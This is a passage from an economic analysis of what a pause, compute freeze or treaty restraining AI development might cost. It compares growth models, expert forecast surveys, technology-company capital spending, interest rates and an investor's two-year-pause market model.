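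The dates are much less believable. GATE's default settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. American productivity figures for 2026 show nothing similar. The model also puts optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, when the largest commitment at the time was $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain the gap, though they think it is partly due to underinvestment. Because investment drives everything else in the model, an economy that invests a small fraction of that sum will automate later, if at all.

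The model still produces rapid growth under three combined assumptions meant to slow it: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt how far automation can go, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth reaches 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest years of the East Asian booms, and becomes explosive near full automation. The growth result is therefore fairly robust, but the model still leaves out delays in adoption and the need for robots to do manual work, as the paper acknowledges. It also leaves out two things that could raise growth further: productivity gains from sources other than AI, and the possibility that AI systems improve their own software very quickly.

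*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) focuses on that last possibility. It models several research sectors that help one another, so that better software speeds up work on chips, for instance, and vice versa. Higher output also funds more research. In the model, growth explodes if these loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, even if no sector would meet that condition alone.

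In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth kept accelerating until output became infinite at a definite date. For example, if output doubles in two years, then in one, and every later doubling takes half as long as the one before, output becomes infinite after four years. No real economy can do this, because it would run out of energy, materials or sites long before. The simulation is therefore better evidence that a sharp acceleration could start than of how far it would go.

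Anton Korinek, the lead author of the Anthropic Institute paper, is also one of the economists behind this simulation. In the paper's model, research adds 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, while in the simulation it can cause a singularity within six years. Almost all of the difference comes from whether AI's contribution to research improves AI itself. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this in the paper and say that their model cannot produce a singularity. They group their extreme scenario with Korinek and Suh's 2024 analysis of the arrival of human-level AI, rather than with the bank and consultancy forecasts that resemble their substantial scenario.

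### The case against double-digit growth

In September 2026, Moll and Imas objected to the growth forecasts common among AI insiders, which range from the 10–15% a year mentioned by Anthropic's chief executive to the doublings of the economy that one of the company's researchers tells people to expect in the 2030s. They think an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun but that GDP will follow it only slowly.

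They first ask how rich people expect to be in 15 years. Growth of 16.6% a year would make a country ten times as rich by then, and a hundred times as rich after 30 years. Few people would predict this if asked about living standards instead of growth rates. The question is a useful check on careless numbers, but it cannot settle whether they are wrong, because someone living in 1750 would have found the wealth of 2026 just as absurd.

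The main argument is that fast growth requires five things at once. AI has to automate work quickly and across the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on whatever it automates. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much economic value. Finally, AI's automation of research has to make technology advance explosively.

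Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI was performing about 1.4% of the economy's tasks (10% use on 14% of tasks). The extreme scenario requires AI to perform 30% by the start of 2030, a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. Software firms might manage that, but hospitals, courts and building sites have rules, customers and physical equipment that change more slowly.

The second requirement concerns what people want to buy. Moll and Imas list jobs too messy to automate, goods whose value lies in a relationship with another person, and scarce physical inputs. If AI makes legal advice almost free, clients spend the savings on childcare, restaurants or a house near the sea rather than on much more legal advice. AI has not made any of these more plentiful. The economy then grows at a rate closer to the growth in supply of the things people still want more of.

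Demand could also be a problem in the extreme scenario. GDP is a third larger in 2030, but total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so owners of capital get nearly all of the increase. They may reinvest it, as GATE's planner does, or they may find that few customers have money for the extra output. Korinek and colleagues leave such shortfalls in demand out of their model. They estimate that transfers of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at its level without AI and still leave everyone else over 20% better off.

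The five conditions necessary for fast growth are far from independent, because AI that could automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere. Treating them as independent therefore makes fast growth look too unlikely. If each had a 70% chance, for example, multiplying the probabilities would give only about a 17% chance that all five hold.

All five conditions may not be necessary, either. The extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with no robots and almost no contribution from faster research, although its assumed gains per task may already include some self-improvement. Trammell and Korinek also get a dramatic acceleration from automated production alone. The list makes more sense as conditions for growth that stays high for many years. Fast adoption and heavy investment might be enough for a single year above 10%.

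Moll and Imas consider growth rates above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and keep their baseline of 4–5%. They call the uncertainty enormous and say they are not making a forecast. They also note that GDP may miss part of what people gain from AI. A free chatbot that answers a medical question well adds little to measured output, so a state could forgo more than its national accounts would measure.

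Moll had already bet on his view against the philosopher William MacAskill. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll pays MacAskill $40,000 if American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. Otherwise MacAskill pays Moll $10,000. MacAskill breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%, so he could think the bet a good one without expecting to win. Growth like that in the final year of the extreme scenario would probably be enough for him to win.

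### Replies from those who expect faster growth

Most replies to the bottleneck argument accept that bottlenecks exist but dispute how long they last. A bottleneck that lasts two years holds back an economy far less than one that lasts twenty. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Potlogea and Ho reach a similar view after trying much tighter bottlenecks in GATE and finding that growth still accelerated greatly in most cases. They find confident scepticism about explosive growth hard to justify, but also reject near-certainty that it will happen.

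Jones and Tonetti stress weak links as strongly as anyone, but even their work allows for fast growth. They simulate the future once with automation continuing as it has in American private business, and once with all of it following the much faster history of the computer industry. In the fastest case, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones. That is within the period when Moll and Imas consider double-digit growth extremely unlikely. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because they think automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. The post is one person's judgement, but it correctly identifies the тiming of automation as the point of disagreement.

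Sevilla and Edelman, two Epoch AI researchers, projected about 10% growth by 2035 in a 2025 podcast, and joked that economists would find the figure insane and AI researchers would find it timid. They expect quick adoption because new abilities can be added to chatbots people already have on their phones, and because firms that insist on paying for human work may lose customers to firms that don't. They may underestimate how much of the economy is unlike software. They also thought it likely that AI would do most of the work of solving one famous problem in mathematics or physics by the end of the decade, and that forecast was not too bold. In September 2026, Moll and Imas could already cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Measured growth has shown no comparable surprise, as Moll and Imas would expect at this stage, but that is also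 consistent with a growth explosion that has not yet begun.

### Which assumptions matter most

The elasticity of substitution, though much discussed, explains little of the gap between these models. GATE uses a parameter of −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, and Korinek and colleagues use 0.5. The growth rates are also fairly close at the same degree of automation. GATE gives growth of a little over 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks, and the extreme scenario gives 15% when AI actually does 30%. With its three brakes on, GATE gives 12% at 40%. The models differ mostly in when, or whether, the economy reaches that level of automation.

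In Korinek and colleagues' model, the three main inputs are each 2.5 to 3 times larger in the extreme scenario than in the modest one. Multiplied together, they make the basic productivity effect 20 times larger. If adoption stayed at the modest level while everything else followed the extreme scenario, that effect would be two-thirds smaller than in the full extreme scenario. Slow adoption by institutions such as hospitals and banks could therefore reduce growth more than any plausible change in the elasticity.

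Over a longer period, physical work and the feedback from research to AI progress probably matter more. Without robots, AI can at most take over cognitive tasks, and the simplified economy above becomes about seven times larger and then stops growing. Without the research feedback, modellers have to assume further AI progress rather than derive it. Past data offer some guidance on adoption and on how readily capital expands, but very little on physical work or research feedback, so estimates for the 2030s and 2040s depend far more on judgement than estimates for 2030 do.

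### Why fast growth needs systems that do not exist yet

A fixed set of AI systems can do only a fixed set of tasks. Once firms have adopted those systems everywhere, they add no further growth, and bottlenecks determine the size of the total gain. Growth stays high in these growth models only because AI keeps taking on new tasks or improving at old ones, and both require systems that nobody has built. The higher the growth rate a forecaster expects, therefore, the more the forecast depends on training new systems.

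The scenarios for 2030 give a rough idea of how much of the productivity effect depends on AI improving beyond existing systems. If use of AI reaches the extreme scenario's 60%, but the affected tasks and the gain per use stay at their starting levels, the basic productivity effect is 0.14 × 0.6 × 0.45, or about 0.04. That is about five-sixths less than the 0.24 in the full scenario. The calculation probably understates what existing systems could do, because the 14% measures the work for which people already use AI rather than all the work for which they could. If existing systems could help with 30% of tasks, about a third of the full effect would remain. In the modest scenario, the same calculation leaves 70% or more of the effect.

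Anthropic expects the extreme scenario to require rapid adoption and AI that improves its own successors. Davidson and colleagues' singularity depends on such self-improvement from the start. GATE's high growth rates come from effective compute that never stops increasing. Sevilla and Edelman expect the largest training run of 2030 to use about 10²⁹ operations, a thousand times more than the largest runs when they spoke. A run of that size would be a hundred thousand times the ceiling in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

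## Forecast surveys and investment data

A growth model can yield almost any growth rate, depending on how capable its author assumes AI will become. We can judge those assumptions by asking well-informed people how likely they think each one is, or by looking at how much money firms are investing on the strength of them. Economists' answers imply that restraint would reduce output by a few per cent by 2030. The largest technology companies' spending, interpreted with an economic model, implies a loss several times larger, but most of that loss comes from the modellers' guesses about future breakthroughs.

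### What economists and AI specialists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The project came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, which may be why only 121 of the 4,866 experts invited were in the final sample. Only two of the 69 economists came from a list of famous economists.

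Respondents first estimated the probability of three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a good assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The average economist gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

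They then forecast American growth, once with no scenario specified and again for each scenario. These are the median answers, in per cent a year:

| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

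Eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison lie between 1.9% and 2.1%, so the economists' 2.5% is relatively high. But even the AI experts' 5.3% is about half the slowest growth that would count as explosive.

The economists gave a forecast for each scenario, so we can estimate how much output slower AI progress would forgo, which few other sources allow. If an agreement held AI to the slow scenario and changed nothing else, their median forecasts imply that annual growth in 2025–29 would fall from 2.5% to 2.0%. Output after five years would be about 2.4% lower, or roughly $700 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. If AI would otherwise have followed the rapid scenario, output would be about 6% lower.

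AI keeps improving until 2030 even in the slow scenario, however, so the scenario does not represent a halt. The difference between the two may be small in programming, where Claude Opus 4.5, released during the survey, was already close to the slow scenario's level. Robots were much further from the level the scenario describes. A world where AI happens to progress slowly may also differ from one where governments restrain it.

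Karger and colleagues also asked economists about two AI policies. The median economist thought that federal spending of 0.4% of GDP a year on AI research and infrastructure would add 0.2 percentage points to growth, and that a tax of $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy users of electricity for AI would have no effect on growth. These answers suggest that economists don't expect growth to depend much on small changes in the pace of AI, but a compute cap would be far harsher than that tax.

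### Whether experts disagree about AI or about economics

Economists' growth forecasts may differ because they expect different AI scenarios or because they disagree about how the same scenario would affect the economy. Karger and colleagues separated these two sources of disagreement by splitting up the statistical variance in economists' forecasts for 2025–29. About 84% of the variance was each economist's own uncertainty, 16% was disagreement about growth within the same AI scenario, and 0.3% was disagreement about which scenario would come true.

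Cunningham had surveyed published forecasts and concluded the opposite, that forecasters disagree about how capable AI will become but mostly agree on the economics. The forecasts he lists support this conclusion. Those that start from AI much like today's add less than three percentage points to annual growth. Korinek and Suh's forecast adds 18 points and GATE's adds 30, and in both, AI eventually does nearly all work.

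Part of the contradiction arises because the two sides looked at different people. The economists in the survey had fairly similar views of AI, so those views could not explain much of the variance, whereas Cunningham's list runs from Acemoglu to modellers of full automation. Another weakness of the calculation is that it merges the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides a good deal of disagreement about AI. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This hardly matters for 2025–29, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 percentage points apart. By a rough calculation, the hidden disagreement accounts for less than 2% of the variance.

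Cunningham's objection matters more for the late 2040s. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so if two economists agree about 2030 but expect very different AI capabilities by 2045, the method treats that as a disagreement about economics. Cunningham could well be right over the decades that an open-ended halt might last.

If AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expects 3.5% growth in the late 2040s. Korinek and Suh's model gives 18% once machines can do everything. The difference in assumed AI capability can't explain the whole gap. The economists also expected slow adoption, ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips to limit growth. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little effect by 2029, but a much weaker one fifteen years later. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have stuck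 too closely to the historical growth rates the survey showed them.

The evidence that would help a government weigh a treaty depends on why experts disagree. Each new model should narrow a disagreement about what AI will be able to do, but if experts disagree about economics, the government might still not know what it would give up even if AI passed every test.

The survey closed before most of the events of 2026. Seven months later, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is the kind of research the rapid scenario describes. Another group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered similar questions in February 2026 and gave the rapid scenario higher odds, but its economic forecasts were much the same. This is some evidence that experts can raise their expectations of AI without raising their expectations of growth. However, the panel also answered before the Navier–Stokes result.

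Recent US growth has given forecasters little reason to change their views. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the first official estimate for that quarter, reports annualized growth of 2.2% in the second quarter and 3.4% in the third. The average is somewhat above 2.5%, but two quarters are weak evidence about growth over five years.

### From capital spending to a productivity forecast

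A survey respondent loses nothing by being wrong, whereas Amazon could lose a great deal. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, therefore tried to work out what the big technology companies must believe about AI from what they spend. They added up capital expenditure, meaning spending on buildings and equipment, at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

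| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The shares are approximate because the firms build worldwide. For comparison, telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP during the boom of the late 1990s.

Later figures are a little higher. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the same firms, excluding Oracle, spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, compared with $690 billion in Wachter and Wachter's table. The rating agency S&P expects six firms, including SpaceX, to spend more than $1.3 trillion by 2027, according to Jiemian News' *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). S&P also expects the firms' free operating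 cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only in 2029.

Wachter and Wachter assume that the firms at least break even, so the last dollar they invest earns just enough to be worth investing. In their model, the amount of equipment a firm wants rises in proportion to AI's productivity, so managers who want 2.7 times as much equipment must think AI has become 2.7 times as productive.

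To get that number, start with the equipment the firms owned before the boom. They were spending $155 billion a year on it, and Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter wears out each year, so the stock was worth 155/0.25, or $620 billion. Now suppose productivity rises by a factor *m*. Over four years, the firms have to replace a quarter of the old stock, expand it to *m* times its size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock three times:

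total spending = 620 × (0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 0.75*m*)

Spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, which gives *m* ≈ 2.7.

The AI sector produced about 3.1% of American output before the boom. If it grows to 2.7 times its size, GDP rises by 0.031 × 1.7, or about 5%. Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a probability of 50%:

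| Further jumps | Probability | AI productivity, compared with before the boom | AI's share of output | Extra GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 2.7 times | 8% | 5% |
| One ("transformative") | 50% | 7.2 times | 19% | 20% |
| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 19.5 times | 39% | 58% |

The range of 5 to 58 points combines one estimate from the investment data, in the first row, with two hypothetical scenarios. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% for the scenarios because it expresses the greatest possible uncertainty, and they chose the dates because industry forecasts cluster around them.

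That makes the table more useful for judging restraint. In the model, the first jump in productivity happened before 2024, and a halt to training would preserve most of that jump's value if firms could keep building data centres to run existing models. The later jumps would presumably need new systems. If a halt prevented them, the loss would be zero in the first row, about 14% of GDP in the second and 53% in the third, for a probability-weighted average of 20%. If the chance of each later jump were 10% instead of 50%, the average would be about 3%, close to what the economists' forecasts imply.

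Wachter and Wachter base their estimates for the years after 2030 on share prices. Dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, are only about 1% of the price. If investors want a real return of 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by 7% a year, which in the model means a 4% chance each year of another jump. Even the moderate scenario then adds about 30% to GDP by 2050. But American companies also return a lot of cash by buying back shares, so low dividends are a poor guide to how fast investors expect the economy to grow.

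### Reasons firms might spend too much

The model overstates the size of the AI sector because the $155 billion spent in 2022 included things like Amazon's warehouses. Correcting for this changes the 5% estimate little. If only half of that spending was for AI, and the other half has stayed constant since, productivity has to jump 4.4-fold instead of 2.7-fold. But the jump then applies to a sector half the size, so the effect on GDP is still about 5%.

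Rising prices are a greater concern. Wachter and Wachter do not adjust for inflation, which they put at 8–12% over the whole period. Baker (2026) reports in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that prices for computers and related equipment rose much faster than that, at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the extra spending therefore buys the same machines at a higher price.

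Managers may also be wrong. Telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than their customers turned out to need, and each company presumably expected to break even. Wachter and Wachter accept this and say their method measures the gain managers expect.

The analysis also accounts for rivalry. In a race where the winner takes most of the market, every firm may invest as if it will win, and together the firms build too much. Wachter and Wachter therefore also model each firm as the sole survivor, which has to justify only its own spending. The implied jumps range from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, so each firm still seems to expect a lot from AI.

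That test doesn't account for defensive spending. A company with a very profitable search engine might spend $100 billion to stop a rival's chatbot from taking its users, and break even by keeping profits it already had. Users might gain very little, yet the whole sum would be counted as a bet on higher productivity. An agreement that bound all the rivals would let them avoid this defensive spending, and the savings would be a benefit of restraint.

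Other errors run the opposite way. Cautious managers may invest too little, as may firms with enough market power to keep AI scarce and expensive. People also often get more value from a product than they pay for, which company profits don't include. GDP, however, includes the cost of replacing worn-out chips, which leaves roughly four of the five points for everything else in the moderate scenario.

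So the first row fairly reflects what the companies expect from technology they already have. Its figure is considerably higher than most task-based studies find, but lower than the total implied by Anthropic's uncorrected 1.8 points a year. Capital spending provides little evidence about the later jumps, which would account for most of the loss from a long halt.

### Interest rates

If people expected to be much richer in ten years, they would save less now, and interest rates would rise. Bond markets might therefore show whether investors expect very fast growth. But the effect depends heavily on how people feel about risk. If fast growth is uncertain, people also have a reason to save as a precaution, which pushes rates back down.

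In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI's effect on the safe interest rate depends heavily on how averse people are to risk. With moderate risk aversion, the rate rises from 3.6% to 3.8% in their moderate scenario and 4.2% in their singularity scenario. In a limiting case where AI makes up the entire economy, the rise is almost two percentage points with low risk aversion and less than 0.1 points with high risk aversion. Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, which could lower yields on US government bonds by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Bond yields could therefore barely rise even if investors thought a singularity quite likely.

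The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by about one percentage point in the year to October 2026. Baker reports that most commentators blame AI spending, but he isn't sure they are right. Investors may instead expect the US Federal Reserve to keep its own rates higher. Even if AI spending is the cause, the rise doesn't show that data centres will pay off, because heavy borrowing to build them pushes up rates either way.

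### The demand that would disappear if spending stopped

Everything so far concerns what AI might add to the economy's productive capacity. Building the data centres also creates work for electricians, construction crews and equipment makers today, and a sudden stop would put many of them out of work. This separate loss from restraint would come at once, even if AI turned out to be useless, and would fade as people found other work.

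Estimates of how much the AI boom adds to American economic growth vary widely. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025. Goldman Sachs put AI's contribution to growth in 2025 at "basically zero", according to Gizmodo.

Much of the confusion comes from imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up all spending and subtract imports. If an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, imports rise by $1 million, and GDP doesn't change. Counting only the investment makes AI look far more important to American growth than it is.

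Treating imports of AI equipment as a drag on growth is also a common mistake. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, says AI investment was holding back American growth because equipment imports "took away" 1.5 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026. Those imports only cancel spending that the same accounts have already added, so GDP would have been much the same without the servers.

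Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, found that AI spending added 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025, but imports offset 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, AI added 0.73 points after subtracting 0.45 for imports, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). That was about a third of the quarter's 2.1% growth.

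*How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026) also puts the share at about a third. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, compared output in the second quarter of 2026 with a year earlier. On the broadest definition, technology investment accounted for 50% of growth. Excluding items such as medical instruments and photocopiers lowered the share to 44%, and subtracting imports lowered it to 36%. He then subtracted a little more for ordinary office computers.

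The third quarter was stronger but less typical. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers at 37.4%. By late November, Kommersant was reporting overall growth of 4.3%. But companies had been rushing to import equipment before a new tariff took effect in December. *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) shows that AI investment and AI imports were about the same size in the revised data, so they roughly cancelled out in the growth figures. A third is a reasonable estimate for a typical recent quarter, but single quarters have ranged from almost nothing to rather more than a third.

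These shares measure what AI spending adds to growth while that spending is rising, not the cost of stopping. If spending levelled off, its contribution to growth would drop to zero, and if spending fell, GDP would fall too.

As a rough upper figure, the five companies would cut about $600 billion a year, or 1.9% of GDP, if they went straight back to their 2022 budgets. In the Federal Reserve economists' figures, imports absorbed about 40–80% of the boost from AI spending, so American producers would lose sales worth 0.4–1.2% of GDP. Much of the remaining loss would fall on Taiwan and Mexico, which supply around half of America's AI-related imports, according to Fortune (2026).

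Shareholders would probably spend less too. Knightley estimates that American households have gained $33 trillion in financial wealth since ChatGPT came out, and that they spend about 1.5 cents of each extra dollar. That spending adds about 0.44% to GDP. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) gives a larger effect, with GDP growth about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth merely stopped growing in 2026. How far a pause would lower share prices is a separate question, but on these figures the total loss of demand might be 1–2% of GDP in the first year.

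A real agreement would probably cost less than that, because companies would still want chips to run the models they have. Other businesses would also quickly hire some of the workers and use some of the materials. Baker describes businesses that can't get construction workers because of the AI boom, and spending on structures other than data centres has been falling since early 2025. Home building shrank at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026. If data centres stopped competing for labour and credit, builders could put up more houses, and the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates to help them.

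In the first year or two of a halt, the lost demand from AI investment might cost more than the lost productivity, and voters would notice it sooner. President Trump has already used the investment boom to argue against regulation, writing in November 2025 that AI investment was making the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world and that too many state-level rules could undermine it.

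## Direct calculations of what a pause would cost

The estimates discussed so far describe AI's effect on growth. Few people have calculated how much of that effect a pause would remove. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asked how much growth the world would lose if developers stopped frontier training while everyone else went on fine-tuning existing models, improving the software around them and reorganising firms to use them. Guthmann had not seen a good analysis of the question. The few existing calculations cover different kinds of restraint, and all depend on guesses about AI in the 2030s.

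### A two-year pause from 2028

The fullest attempt to calculate the cost of a pause is a computer model that one private investor published in May 2026. The investor owned a lot of AI shares and wanted to know how far a pause would lower their price and how strong the political opposition to a pause would be. The investor admits that some of the model's assumptions are fairly arbitrary.

In the scenario, job losses and alarming accidents persuade governments in late 2027 to treat AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. An international agency then enforces drastic limits for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90%, and AI's abilities improve at a fifth of the unrestricted rate. Companies use some of the idle chips to run existing models, and robotics continues much as before. After the pause, regulators allow AI to progress at half the unrestricted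 rate. The investor assumes that without a pause, economic growth would climb to 30% a year by 2040, a figure chosen mainly as a guess at what markets will expect in 2028.

On these assumptions, the S&P 500 loses 27.8% of its value at once, or about $20 trillion:

| | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
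| Large cloud companies | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Frontier AI developers | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Companies outside AI | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

Share prices of companies outside AI fall at first because frightened investors sell everything and some investors have to raise cash to cover their loans. A year later these prices have recovered almost completely. Cheaper borrowing would help the companies, since the investor expects interest rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without one.

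The model also puts the AI revenue forgone by 2040 at about $112 trillion in present value, meaning that distant losses count for less. These are some of the yearly figures behind it:

| AI revenue, $ trillion | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.93 | 1.52 | 3.84 | 32.4 | 200.6 |
| Two-year pause | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.67 | 7.4 | 26.0 |

Of the roughly $543 trillion in undiscounted losses, only $1.8 trillion falls during the pause itself, in 2028 and 2029. The rest comes later, when AI revenue would be far larger. If revenue stood still for two years and then grew as it would have without a pause, it would reach about $101 trillion in 2040, and the yearly losses would add up to about $342 trillion. So the delay alone accounts for a little over 60% of the undiscounted loss, and the assumption that regulators hold AI to half speed for ten years after the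 pause accounts for most of the remainder. In the investor's tests, the length of the pause barely changes the fall in share prices, which is 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year pause.

Forgone revenue also differs from forgone output. If a client pays an AI company instead of a law firm, AI revenue rises by the whole fee, but the economy gains only the difference in cost or quality. The model also produces an $840 trillion fall in the value of AI companies, which is impossible to reconcile with an index worth $72 trillion.

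The investor tested how the immediate fall in the S&P 500 depends on training dependence and on how central AI is to economic growth:

| | Training dependence 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is one technology among several | −18.9% | −22.5% | −25.0% |
| Middle case | −22.2% | −27.8% | −31.2% |
| AI is the main driver of growth | −24.6% | −31.8% | −35.9% |

The fall stays between 24% and 31% when the tests vary the speed of progress after the pause, the growth in computing power or the number of easy tasks left for AI. This range is suspiciously narrow for such an uncertain subject. None of the published tests varies the 30% growth rate, which matters more than anything in the tables. If investors in 2027 expected growth nearer the 4–5% that Moll and Imas consider reasonable, AI shares would have much less value to lose.

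A fall in share prices is a poor measure of what a country gives up. Investors who sell AI shares buy something else, and over a few years workers and capital follow them into other industries. The direct effect on spending would be modest: at the 1.5 cents per dollar of wealth that Knightley uses, a $20 trillion loss would cut household spending by $300 billion, or about 1% of GDP, even if American households owned all the shares. But everyone with a pension would see the fall, and the investor expects it to create moderate political pressure to weaken the pause.

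### How far a limit on computing slows AI

The investor assumed that a pause would slow AI fivefold. A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project gives a rough estimate for a milder measure, which would let developers keep all their chips but add no more for training or experiments. With the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, AI fully automates programming in 2030 if nothing changes, and in 2039 if computing power stops growing at the start of 2027. Progress that would have taken three years then takes twelve, so the freeze slows AI about fourfold.

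Most of the effect comes from experiments. The modellers think that ten times as much computing for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive, while a hundred times as many programmers might make it three times as productive. Computing is growing two- to threefold a year, and the research workforce by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Each year, then, extra computing multiplies research effort by about 1.4 and extra people multiply it by about 1.15. Computing's share of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, is

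ln 1.4 / (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15) ≈ 0.7

A freeze removes that 70% gradually, because researchers keep the chips they already have. Progress in algorithms slows towards 30% of its normal speed, averaging about 50% over the first twelve years. Training runs also stop getting bigger, which roughly halves the speed of progress again.

If the freeze begins in 2029 instead, it would delay automated programming by only about a year, to March 2031, because developers would by then own most of the chips they need. The step from automated programming to superintelligence would still take four years instead of 1.3. Other estimates put the slowdown from a complete stop to chip production at between 1.3 and 3 times, so the fourfold figure is far from settled.

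Under a freeze on computing, better models still arrive, but later, so a state forgoes their value for some years. Under a halt, it would forgo that value permanently. An early freeze costs more than a late one and delays better models longer. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also restrict algorithm research, which would prevent most of the progress that a freeze alone allows.

### Restraint with 80% growth

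Plan A allows so much growth that its supporters hardly count it as an economic sacrifice. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." According to a footnote to the plan, quoted by a reader under the AI Futures Project's announcement, world GDP would grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year, and would grow even faster without the limits on AI and robots.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario by the investor behind the pause model, notes that American growth in the scenario reaches a little over 80% a year in 2033 and stays there until 2039. This happens even though the deal lets each country's production of robots and chips grow no more than fourfold a year, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. The investor considers 80% too high and guesses 30–60%, under restrictions that would probably be weaker than Plan A's. Both estimates are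 far above anything the economists in the forecasting surveys expect.

If growth that fast is possible at all, forgone value is an odd measure. Suppose output would have grown 2,000-fold without a deal and grows 200-fold with one. The deal then costs 90% of the output the world could have had, but people are still 200 times richer than when it began, and few voters would feel that as a loss. They would feel quite differently about a near-total pause of unlimited length, which the AI Futures Project discusses as Plan S. According to the same review, growth would be much slower under Plan S, and political support would therefore be weaker. Plan A could fund a dividend of $45,000 for every American in 2032, which would help greatly in keeping voters' support.

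### A worked example for 2030

For the next few years, the growth scenarios of Korinek and colleagues allow a simpler calculation. Anthropic's presentation of them puts American GDP in 2030 at $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion or $44.4 trillion, in 2025 prices. AI accounts for gains of 1.6%, 8.3% and 32.4%, so each scenario implies GDP of about $33.5 trillion without AI. The yearly loss from a halt is then

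$33.5 trillion × gain from AI × training dependence

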